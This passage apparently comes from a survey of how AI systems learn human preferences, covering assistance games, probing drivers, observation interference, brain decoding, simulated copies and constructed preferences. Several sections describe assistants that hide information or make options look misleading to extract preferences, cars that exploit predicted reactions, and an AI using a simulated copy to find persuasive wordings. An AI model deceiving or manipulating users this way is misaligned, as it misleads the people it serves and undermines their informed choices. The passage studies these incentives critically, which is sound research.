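If she makes only what she likes best, the robot concludes that she clearly prefers staples and makes too many of them. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in reward but shows the robot that she values the two almost equally. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. The shared reward makes it worthwhile for her to teach and for the robot to learn, without either being told to.

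The robot also has to know how she is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should conclude from one action depends on the person's whole strategy. When she makes two staples, the robot's best estimate of θ is 0.25 if she is acting as if alone, but about 0.22 if she is teaching in the way just described. The difference is small here, but a robot that mistook a demonstration for ordinary behaviour could be badly wrong in a more complicated task.

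Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant must plan while unsure of the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the assistant needs to remember only the current state of the world and its current beliefs about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues then reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Even so, most games researchers studied before 2025 had around ten possible goals or fewer.

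Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, described in the first section, had vastly more possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method failed at it because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the player from building to do the work itself.

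The AssistanceZero system separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, and the system uses these predictions to plan ahead. In a study with 16 people, players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

The assistant needed a simulated player to train with, and the choice of player made a large difference. Simulated players that tried to maximise their reward finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants that trained with the reward-maximising players did worst. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of five real people.

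*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots. Using a larger language model to play the user produced better assistants only if the researchers had first trained that model on real users' messages. So assistance games still depend on an assumption about how people act, and the assistant performs worse if that assumption is wrong.

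Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how to train language models this way. The REVOIR system of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, described in the previous section, already treats a conversation as an assistance game. Researchers disagree about whether assistance games give an AI a reason to manipulate people, a question covered in a later section.

### Actions that test a person

A machine can also learn about someone by provoking a reaction without telling her. A self-driving car that is about to change lanes needs to determine whether the driver beside it is paying attention. If attentive and distracted drivers both keep straight on while nothing happens, watching them doesn't show which is which. But suppose nine in ten attentive drivers brake when the car edges towards them, and only two in ten distracted drivers do. If the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises from 50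 to 82 percent.

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that chooses such moves for itself. The car has a reward function for each kind of driver, and the distracted driver's gives less weight to avoiding collisions. It uses these functions to predict how each kind of driver would react to its possible moves. It then looks for the move that should most reduce its uncertainty about the driver, while also considering its own safety and progress.

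Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this in a driving simulator. They either watched the road or played a game on a phone while the car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into an intersection. The car identified whether they were paying attention more accurately than a car that only observed them. It also pulled back or braked less sharply when the driver seemed distracted.

The study was small, and it tested attention rather than values. Sadigh and colleagues expect the same method to work for goals and preferences. They assumed that the driver's state stays fixed, but acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car tests her. The car would then be measuring a trait that its own test had changed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) makes the same assumption and leaves drivers who adapt to future work.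 Sadigh and colleagues also did not ask whether people would accept being tested this way.

A car that can predict how people will react can also use those reactions to its advantage. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, by the same researchers, a car merges in front of a human driver because it predicts that she will brake. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a related problem with cars that talk to their drivers. Such a car influences the behaviour it observes. If it tells the driver to look at the road and she does, it has learned that she responds to the request, but not whether she would have looked anyway.

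### Hiding information to learn a preference

An assistant can also influence a choice by changing what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. They say an assistant interferes when it takes an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects would have. They found that even an assistant that fully shares her goals sometimes has reason to do this.

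In one example, a woman must choose between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both computers are built around ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant therefore makes one of them look like a graphics machine. Her choice now shows which type she prefers, and the assistant can use this when it schedules a later job for her.

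This works because she picks the computer that looks best and has no other way to tell the assistant what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, the best result is possible only if the assistant interferes or the person chooses unnaturally. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't change this, because she has the information the assistant lacks.

The incentive disappears if the two can send each other messages. The assistant can then achieve the best result without interfering, while she chooses naturally and takes what she sees at face value. The incentive also disappears if she uses her choice as a code, picking the first computer whenever she prefers graphics machines, even if she would rather use the second one for this job. Few people would use such a code without agreeing on it beforehand.

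The result about messages assumes that sending them takes no time or effort and that both sides understand them. In practice, questions take time, and Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make too many decisions to ask about each one. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knew the assistant's strategy could still judge correctly how likely each possibility was. Most users would not know the strategy, though, and the woman in the example would believe something false about one of the computers.

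Mistakes in a person's choices can give the assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1, the results are:

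| She reads | Chance she picks the better setting | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| The manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

An assistant designed to get her the best result would hide the manual. Emmons and colleagues say this is because a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include the manual's length. She does worse because the rule makes her careless when she learns that little is at stake. The paper relies on proofs and simulations, so whether real people behave like this is an open question. In one simulation, the person chose among five products almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four of them, which in effect made the choice for her.

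### Learning from existing records

If an AI learns from a person's messages, purchases or browsing history from before they started using it, it can be sure that it did not cause that behavior.

Language models can now draw conclusions from disorganised records. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that turns screenshots of a person's computer into statements about her preferences and intentions, each with a confidence level. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) looks for the motives behind a person's behaviour by connecting observations like these, first within a conversation or a day and then over longer periods. A person may find it hard to describe these motives, so the system may detect something that an interview would miss.

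But Gumbo, the assistant that uses the screenshots, keeps collecting them while it helps. If it suggests that she reply to an email and she does, the next screenshot shows behaviour that it influenced. Only the screenshots from before its first suggestion are free of its influence.

Old records may leave out things the person could see at the time, as Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A doctor might stop a treatment because a patient looks unwell. If the file contains only normal test results, her decision looks like a mistake, and an AI may draw the wrong conclusion about what she values. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest changes to the recorded information that would make the decisions look sensible. These changes can help show where something may be missing, but they don't prove what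 the doctor saw.

A person may also have been learning while the records were being made. The meals she cooked in her first month of cooking, for example, may reflect what she could manage more than what she likes to eat. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods assume a person behaves the same way throughout, and develops a method for people who are still improving.

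An AI that has only records cannot test its guesses by asking a question or offering a new option. If a woman never had the chance to work part-time, her employment history won't show whether she would have taken it.

The records may also reflect other people's influence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An AI that later learned from the same purchases could draw the same false conclusion, even though it had no part in the manipulation.

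## Reading values from the brain or from a simulated copy

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about the limits of learning values from behaviour does not cover an AI that can also see what happens in a person's brain before she acts. Researchers can already predict some choices from brain activity, though with many errors. Some theorists have imagined an AI that scans a brain in enough detail to read the person's values or run a copy of her.

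### Why look inside

Alice, the poker player in the previous section, would call Bob's bet whether she hoped to win or to flatter him, so her call doesn't reveal which she wants. For such cases, Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in people's mental models. Someone who thinks "I wish I were rich" is comparing two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong counts that comparison as a partial preference, whether or not the person ever acts on it.

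To read such a preference, a scanner would have to find the activity that stands for "I" and for "rich" among billions of neurons. Armstrong suggests testing candidate patterns of activity. A pattern that represents wealth should help predict facts about money and vary with the patterns for things people associate with money. But an AI that searches enough patterns will find some that pass these tests by accident.

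Another reason to read values from the brain or a simulated copy is that people are bad at identifying their own motives. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the photo they had rejected. Very few noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring it. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had originally chosen looked solemn. An interviewer would have recorded his answer as a preference for smiling faces.

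### Values as the brain's estimates of reward

Reading values from a brain requires knowing what to look for, and *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers one of the more detailed suggestions. The usual concept of a preference treats the mind as a black box that takes in a situation and puts out a decision. In one test, young children point at a tray of two treats or a tray of five, and get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. Under a black-box account, this would mean that they prefer fewer treats.

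A black box also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and landowners hardly missed the control they had lost. An AI that knew that landowners wanted this control, but not why, could not have predicted their reaction.

Sotala's alternative borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning. Reward is what a system receives at a given moment, while the value of a situation is all the reward it can expect from then on:

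$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s\right]$$

Here s is the situation, each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and seeing a snake has a reward of −10 for someone who fears snakes. If a zoo visit always leads to seeing a snake, being at the zoo has a value of −9, and accepting an invitation to the zoo has a value of −8.1. Sotala points out that fear spreads in much this way, so people who avoid zoos because of snakes may become anxious about any situation where someone might invite them to a zoo.

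On this account, people form concepts that group situations with similar expected reward, and the brain stores its estimate of that reward partly as affect, a good or bad feeling attached to the concept. A person's values are the concepts that have acquired these feelings, and she may care about them for their own sake even after the original reward is gone. The feelings also depend on her state, as they should if they track expected reward. For example, rats normally dislike intense salt, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state.

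A value learner would first work out what the person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. If the learner was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate the rewards she would get from living with that outcome and how she would come to value it as a result.

That last step could favour outcomes that change her. Sotala therefore suggests that the AI judge its own actions by the same map, so that it would not rewrite her brain if doing so went against her present values. But the proposal would still let the AI nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy, as long as this didn't conflict with her present values. The AI would infer her permission from its own map of her values, so a mistake in the map could lead it to nudge her in a way she would have refused.

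Sotala concedes that the definition is too vague to yield new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. The definition also focuses on what people like, although wanting and liking depend on separate processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala focuses on liking because wanting something without liking it intuitively seems closer to a compulsion than to a value, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

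### Competing valuation systems

Since the 1950s, many economists have held only that people behave as if they were maximising utility. Muehlhauser and Helm report that neuroscientists have since found neurons in primate brains whose firing rates encode how much the animal values each available action. But at least two kinds of process produce these values. A "model-free" process repeats actions that were rewarded before, while a "model-based" process predicts where an action will lead and evaluates the predicted result.

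Suppose a woman's usual café used to serve coffee worth 8 to her, but its new owner serves coffee worth 2. Another café's coffee is worth 5. A simple model-free process adjusts its estimate of the usual café's coffee after each cup by a fraction of the reward prediction error, the difference between the actual and expected reward. If the fraction is a tenth, the estimate falls from 8 to 7.4 after one cup and drops below 5 only after seven. A model-based process would send her to the other café as soon as she learned about the change. If both processes influence her, she may keep buying the coffee even while complaining about it.

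The Boltzmann rule would treat her bad cups as random mistakes or as evidence that she likes them. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest attributing them to the model-free system, and using neuroscience to predict when that system will control her choices. The model-based system might contain a "hidden" utility function that is more consistent than the preferences her behaviour shows, and researchers might be able to extract it directly.

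This would help solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it gives a physical reason for calling some choices mistakes. But someone still has to decide that the model-based system's values are the ones that count as hers. Muehlhauser and Helm's reason is that people would endorse that system's values if they understood their brains better, but this won't always be true. A smoker who plans his drive home around a late-night shop is using model-based reasoning to get cigarettes he may wish he didn't want. And a woman who greets her neighbour every morning out of habit may care about doing so.

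### What brain recordings can predict

In 2011, Levy and colleagues tested whether brain activity could predict choices that people had not yet faced. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the data. Participants looked at 20 consumer goods one at a time in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers recorded activity in two regions that respond to value, the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Afterwards, participants chose between every pair of goods twice, for a total of 380 choices.

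The researchers predicted that each person would choose whichever item had produced the stronger activity. They were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the pairs of items whose activity ranked farthest apart, they were right 83 percent of the time. People switched their choice on 9.3 percent of the repeated pairs, but a perfect fixed ranking of the items would still have predicted about 95 percent of choices.

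Much of the shortfall comes from noise in the measurements. Noise also makes the link between activity and choice look weaker than it is. In a simple linear model, the estimated strength of the link is roughly

$$\hat{\beta} \approx \beta \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{activity}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{activity}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here β is the true strength, and the two σ² terms are the variances of the real activity and of the measurement error. If the error's variance is three times the activity's, the estimate shrinks to a quarter of its true size. An AI that relied on this estimate would treat a person as nearly indifferent between things she clearly ranks. Webb and colleagues could correct for this only in part. Their brain data predicted choices barely as well as the goods' prices and quality ratings, which are available without a scanner. Using both worked better than using either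 alone, so the scans may contain some information that the prices and ratings lack.

Smith, Camerer and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, also recorded people while they were not making decisions. They fitted a model relating brain responses to choices, then used it to predict choices about new items and choices by new groups of people. Bernheim, a member of the team, had a similar way of correcting hypothetical answers in his snack experiment. The model could use every small cube of the brain that the scanner measured, but a penalty reduced most of the weights to zero to keep it from fitting noise. According to Webb and colleagues, when the model was fitted to a person's own data, it predicted 61 percent of the choices held back for testing.

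Newer studies report higher numbers, but on easier or different tasks. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), researchers used MRI to predict whether people would repeat their last choice or switch. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with an average of 52 percent when they shuffled the data. This shows that the signals help predict a person's next choice in a task where she learns from rewards, but it doesn't show what she would want outside that task.

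*Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* reports that people's choices between rewards at different times could be inferred from electrode recordings of individual brain cells with 73 to 78 percent accuracy, depending on the brain region. The researchers used only cells already found to be linked to choice, took each cell's activity at its most informative moment, and pooled cells from all the participants. The figures are good evidence that these regions carry information about choices, but they don't measure how well an AI could read one person.

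Electrodes on the scalp are much easier to use. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system that connects such recordings to a language model so that the model can adjust its output to what the user seems to like. Its decoder distinguished two preference categories better than chance for all ten participants, but accuracy varied from person to person, and performance was limited without calibration on the individual user. An assistant would therefore have to collect labelled examples from its user, probably by asking her, before it could rely on her brain signals.

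### What a brain signal stands for

Even a recording without noise would need interpretation. Activity in part of the striatum tracks how good something is to a person, but also how much it matters to them, whether good or bad. Suppose the signal is strong for eight in ten foods a woman loves, six in ten she loathes and two in ten she doesn't care about. If she sees equal numbers of each, only half of the strong signals will come from foods she loves. An AI that inferred love from every strong signal would often serve her food she loathes.

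There is some evidence for a more general value signal. *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value* reports that researchers could tell from activity in three brain regions whether a gamble was worth a lot or a little to a participant. A decoder trained on gambles with known odds also worked on gambles with unknown odds, and vice versa. The rewards were all money, so this doesn't show that the same pattern would apply to friendship or honesty. The signal in one of the regions, part of the prefrontal cortex, was also less reliable in people with opioid addiction, for whom an AI would especially need to distinguish cravings from values.

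Detecting that a person wants something also doesn't show that they endorse wanting it. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. Even if a scanner detected her desire for cake with complete accuracy, it would need a different signal to detect her wish to be rid of that desire. Someone would then have to decide which of the two the AI should serve.

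Decoders trained on choices don't settle this. Levy's and Smith's teams both judged their predictions by whether they matched what people chose. If Mary usually gives in and eats the cake, a decoder trained on her choices will learn to treat the brain activity that precedes giving in as the sign of what she values, the same mistake an AI would make if it only watched her. To avoid this, researchers need a theory of which activity counts as a value before they match that activity to anything. Sotala's and Armstrong's definitions are two such theories. Armstrong accepts that locating preferences in mental models is the designer's decision and isn't required by any fact about the brain.

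### Whether scanning avoids influence

Reading a preference with a brain scanner may disturb it, even though the person doesn't have to speak or choose. She has only a few things in mind at any given moment. To learn whether she would move abroad, the AI will usually have to make her think about moving abroad, by showing her a picture or asking a question. Armstrong's proposal relies on short hypothetical questions to bring out the mental models that a scanner would read.

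How the AI presents the options can also affect what it measures. Muehlhauser and Helm cite evidence that the brain usually encodes value relative to a changing reference point, such as what the person is looking at or what she thinks she owns. If the AI showed her one house for longer than another, it might raise the signal it was trying to measure for that house.

Brain activity can also change along with a person's preferences. The Society for Neuroscience's *Brain Activity Predicts People's Choices* (2009) describes a study in which researchers scanned people before and after they chose between holiday destinations. Within minutes, someone who picked Greece over Thailand rated Greece higher and Thailand lower than before. Activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, rose for the chosen place and fell for the rejected one.

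Part of a shift like this can appear without any change of mind. If she liked Greece slightly more all along and her first ratings were noisy, she would tend both to choose Greece and to rate it higher the second time. But if making the choice did change her preference, the second scan measured the new one. A scan can avoid the distortions of putting an answer into words, but it can't recover a preference that the question has already changed.

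### Simulated copies

An AI with a working simulation of a person's brain could avoid this problem by questioning the copy instead of the person. It could then restart the copy from the same state and ask again in different words. Sotala notes that the order in which someone thinks through moral dilemmas may determine her conclusions, because an intuition she overrides in one dilemma may be weaker in the next. The AI can see a living person work through the dilemmas in only one order, but it could try many orders on the copy and find out which of her conclusions depend on the order.

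The simulations in Park and colleagues' study were language models answering from an interview transcript. Simulating the brain itself would require a scan of the entire brain and a way to run it, and nobody has either. Some critics think people will build human-level AI well before they can make such a scan, so a plan that depends on one would come too late.

The copy's answers would also need interpreting. If half of the restarted copies say they would move abroad and half say they wouldn't, the AI has learned that the person has no settled view, but not what to do for her. The AI could also use the copy to learn how to persuade her. It could try a thousand wordings of a question on the copy, then ask the real woman the version that produces the answer easiest to satisfy.

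A copy detailed enough to react as she would may also be detailed enough to feel what she would feel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm an AI could do to minds inside its own computations, for example by creating conscious simulations of people to study their psychology and deleting them afterward. If an AI asked a thousand questions and used a hundred fresh copies for each, it would create and discard a hundred thousand copies to learn about one person. Some of those questions would concern pain, grief or fear, and the most accurate way to answer them would be to put a copy through the experience.

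A value learner faces this danger before it knows much about what people consider wrong, so its designers would have to forbid such experiments in advance. They could limit the learner to rough simulations that predict answers without reproducing the mind behind them, but nobody knows how much detail makes a simulation conscious. Another suggestion is to store anything that might be a mind so that a wiser system could revive it later. This would prevent its permanent loss but would not undo any suffering it had already experienced.

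### Checking a scan against the person

Suppose an AI scans a man's brain and reports that he secretly wants to leave his family. He denies it. He may be deceiving himself, or the AI may have a bug, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. Some critics argue that people should not trust any such reading until scans and introspection have been compared over decades and the scans have proved more reliable. That comparison would require asking people many questions, which scanning was supposed to make unnecessary.

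Others reply that introspection is too unreliable to be the standard. The men who praised the smile of a woman they had rejected would have said an accurate scan was wrong. On this view, designers should build the AI on sound scientific principles and test it where possible. That seems right but incomplete, because the possible tests are mostly easy ones, such as whether a person enjoyed the meal the AI predicted she would. Predicting meals correctly would be weak evidence that the AI can tell whether a man wants to leave his family, and an AI that overruled his denial on that basis could do great harm. Until there is a better test, his denial should count heavily.

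### Consent and neural data

A person in a scanner can't easily withhold her brain's response to a picture the way she could decline to answer an interview question, so her consent has to cover the scan, what the AI may look for, and what it may do with the results. It should also cover later analysis, because a better decoder could find things in the recording that nobody could read when she consented.

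Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and a similar change in Connecticut took effect in July 2026. Connecticut requires consent before a company processes such data, while California gives people a right to limit its use. Colorado's rule covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone, so it may not cover a device that reads preferences. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a desire that an AI infers from a woman's purchases is not neural data, even if a device could read the same desire from her brain.

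## Whether a question reveals a preference or creates one

An AI that asks, watches or scans a person can uncover a preference only if she already has one. Many psychologists think people often don't. They think a person who is asked a question often puts together an answer from whatever comes to mind, and that this "constructed preference" did not exist before the question. So even an AI that records her answer perfectly could be recording a preference it just helped create.

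Researchers can test whether a question reveals a preference or creates one by changing a detail of the question that has nothing to do with what the person wants. If her answer stays the same, she probably had a preference already. If it changes a lot, part of it came from the question.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, a student first said whether she would buy it for the last two digits of her social security number in dollars. She then named the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so she had a reason to be honest. For the keyboard, students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

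Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. They seemed to know which product they liked better, but not how much either was worth to them.

Suppose a woman would find any price from $5 to $30 reasonable for an average wine, and any price from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Her digits are 25, so she is asked whether she would buy each wine at $25. That price falls inside both ranges, so she could say yes or no. If she happens to accept the average wine, she will accept the rare one too, and she will later name prices above $25 for both. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An AI that checked her answers against one another would find them consistent, and might wrongly conclude that they came from a settled preference.

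The students may have relied on the number because they didn't know what a keyboard was worth. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people. They asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked the rest nothing. Everyone then named the real payment they would need to hear noises of various lengths. They asked for an average of 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 44 cents after no question. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though people knew what they were pricing.

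The question also changed what people did. People asked the 50-cent question demanded too much in more rounds than people asked no question, so they listened to fewer noises (2.8 against 4.1) and earned less ($1.53 against $2.06). The 10-cent question made no significant difference, so the effect came from the number in the question rather than from being asked.

Early questions can outweigh later ones. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises. Before pricing each one, they answered a hypothetical question about 10, 50 or 90 cents, with the amounts in rising or falling order. By the third noise, all of them had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63. An AI's first question in an hour-long interview may therefore shape many of the person's later answers.

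Arbitrary numbers had less effect on comparisons between different experiences. In a version with 90 students and longer noises, those with high social security digits demanded $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low digits $3.55. But when the students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream, their digits didn't significantly affect where they put it. So an AI has more reason to trust the order of someone's preferences than their strength. It still needs to know how strong they are whenever it has to trade one against another.

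The usual size of these effects is less certain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated one of the experiments and presented the result as a failure to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. According to Maniadis's summary, real money made no discernible difference, and non-random numbers had larger effects than random ones. A price suggested by an AI assistant might therefore have a larger effect, since it would not look random to the user.

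### Defending a choice one never made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran the research described in the previous section, in which men praised a face they had rejected. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swapped photographs at the time. When the researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

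Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with the comparisons that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. In a fifth of the trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had picked it, and asked why. They noticed 9 percent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

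This does not show that 91 percent of the preferences changed. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice without objecting to the swap, and others described the swaps afterwards in a questionnaire. Many also had weak preferences to begin with. Participants' choices matched the existing labels for these answers only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. People would presumably notice if an assistant misreported a choice they cared about, such as whether to leave their job.

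The later effects are more worrying. Wu recounts other experiments in which swapped faces influenced people's next choices, and secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. An assistant that misheard its user and told her "you said you preferred the first plan" could create the preference it had wrongly recorded. Asking her to confirm its summary would be a weak safeguard, because she might accept the mistake as her own view.

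### Coming to prefer what one has chosen

Making a real choice may also change a person's preferences. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. The second time, they tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many studies have followed this design, including the holiday study in the previous section.

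As with the holiday study, noisy ratings could produce this pattern without any change of mind. Chen and Risen raised this objection to the whole design in 2010. Suppose a woman's liking for two snacks is really 6 and 5, but she happens to rate both at 5.5. She then has an 80 percent chance of choosing the one she likes better. If her second ratings are right on average, the chosen snack will average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8, and the rejected one will average 5.2. The gap of 0.6 reflects a preference she already had, which her choice helped the researchers detect.

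To correct for this, they had some people rate the items twice before choosing. A choice cannot affect ratings that came before it, so any spread in this group must come from noise. Subtracting it from the spread found with the usual procedure leaves the effect of choosing.

Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, used this control with snacks and hungry participants. One group rated how much they liked each snack. Another bid on them, and some bids could lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average change between the first and second measurement for pairs of snacks that people had valued about equally.

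| | Choice between the two measurements | Choice after both |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for rejected snacks (scale of 1 to 8) | −0.34 | −0.41 |
| Bids for chosen snacks that were for sale | +14 cents | −2 cents |
| Bids for rejected snacks that were for sale | −26 cents | −3 cents |

Chen and Risen's objection explained all of the apparent effect on liking ratings, but little of the effect on bids. Choosing between snacks raised or lowered bids for a snack by about 15 to 25 Australian cents, when bids averaged less than two dollars. A second experiment again found the effect for snacks that people could buy, but not reliably for snacks they couldn't. Voigt and colleagues suggest that liking ratings may be too unreliable to show an effect that exists. No effect appeared when people already clearly preferred one snack.

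Other researchers avoided the objection by using a choice that people's existing preferences couldn't affect. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes a study in which people pressed a key to pick between two hidden holiday destinations. Chance decided which one they got, yet they later rated it higher.

Hornsby and Love then tested whether a choice could affect views on a different matter. They asked 953 Americans to vote for one of two invented politicians, who differed only in something trivial, such as whether they liked cats or dogs. After the vote, the politicians revealed randomly assigned, opposing views on abortion, immigration or trade. Participants then marked their own view on a scale from 1 to 100, where 100 was full agreement with the right-wing position. The median was 56 among those whose candidate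 took that position and 39 among those whose candidate took the left-wing one. The difference was large among Republicans (82 against 49.5) but not statistically significant among Democrats.

Because the researchers assigned the views at random, noise in earlier answers cannot explain the difference. But participants marked their own view immediately, beside a picture of the candidate and a question about "your candidate's" opinion, so some may have been briefly expressing loyalty to the candidate. The result is good evidence that a trivial choice can affect what people say about abortion a minute later, but weak evidence about their views a month later.

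### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Armstrong's proposal for learning values starts from this instability. People have few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea to a friend isn't thinking about her own taste in music, though she could answer a question about it immediately. Armstrong wants an AI to take account of these preferences without changing them, and to learn from the pattern when a person's answers conflict.

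The basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison inside a person's own mental model. Suppose a woman imagines that two of her friends are having an affair, and that a third friend either knows about it or believes a false story. If she values honesty, she judges the second situation to be worse. Her model contains a few facts about her friends and leaves out the rest of the world. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong writes such a judgement as a function J that compares two sets of imagined situations, with

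$$J(S_1, S_2) = -J(S_2, S_1)$$

The sign shows which one she prefers, and the size shows how strongly. J has a value only for the few pairs she compares.

To bring such a model to mind, Armstrong uses a one-step hypothetical. This is a short event, such as a question, an email or something on a television in the background, that makes her imagine a situation and judge it. She doesn't have to reply. The proposal links every possible event h of this kind to the model M and judgement J that it would produce:

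$$h \mapsto (M_h, J_h)$$

The event has to be short and the first of its kind within a limited period, perhaps a week. The person's state of mind should stay close to normal. These conditions limit how much the AI can change her and rule out a long conversation in which each question builds on the last. The subject can be new to her, such as whether a tribe of Neanderthals discovered today should have human rights. The aim is to learn what she would think when she first meets the problem, rather than what she would think if she were wiser.

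The AI can ask her only one first question a week, so it could never ask her thousands of them. It has to estimate how she would react to each one, and it asks very few.

Some questions set off a long chain of reasoning. One example is whether ten firefighters should have tried to save a relic from the Notre-Dame fire if there was a 10 percent chance that all of them would die. One person might answer at once that no object is worth a life, which is a single partial preference. Another might weigh the relic's history, believers' feelings and the firefighters' ages. Armstrong treats this second answer as a collection of partial preferences, held together by a further preference about how to reason.

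### Pricing a small violin

*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the proposal with a person deciding what to pay for a small violin. If the AI could know her answer to every possible first question, at every hour and in every wording, the answers would be scattered, with an average of about 5.5.

Her answers would also contain patterns. She might give different prices in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and her price might change when she is told, correctly, that the violin is handmade. If the AI had fewer evening answers, it could give them extra weight, which in Armstrong's example raises the average a little. Or it could ask which time of day represents her best, and whether her liking for handmade things is a lasting taste or a passing reaction to a pleasant word. To decide, it would look at her meta-preferences, her preferences about what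 her preferences should be.

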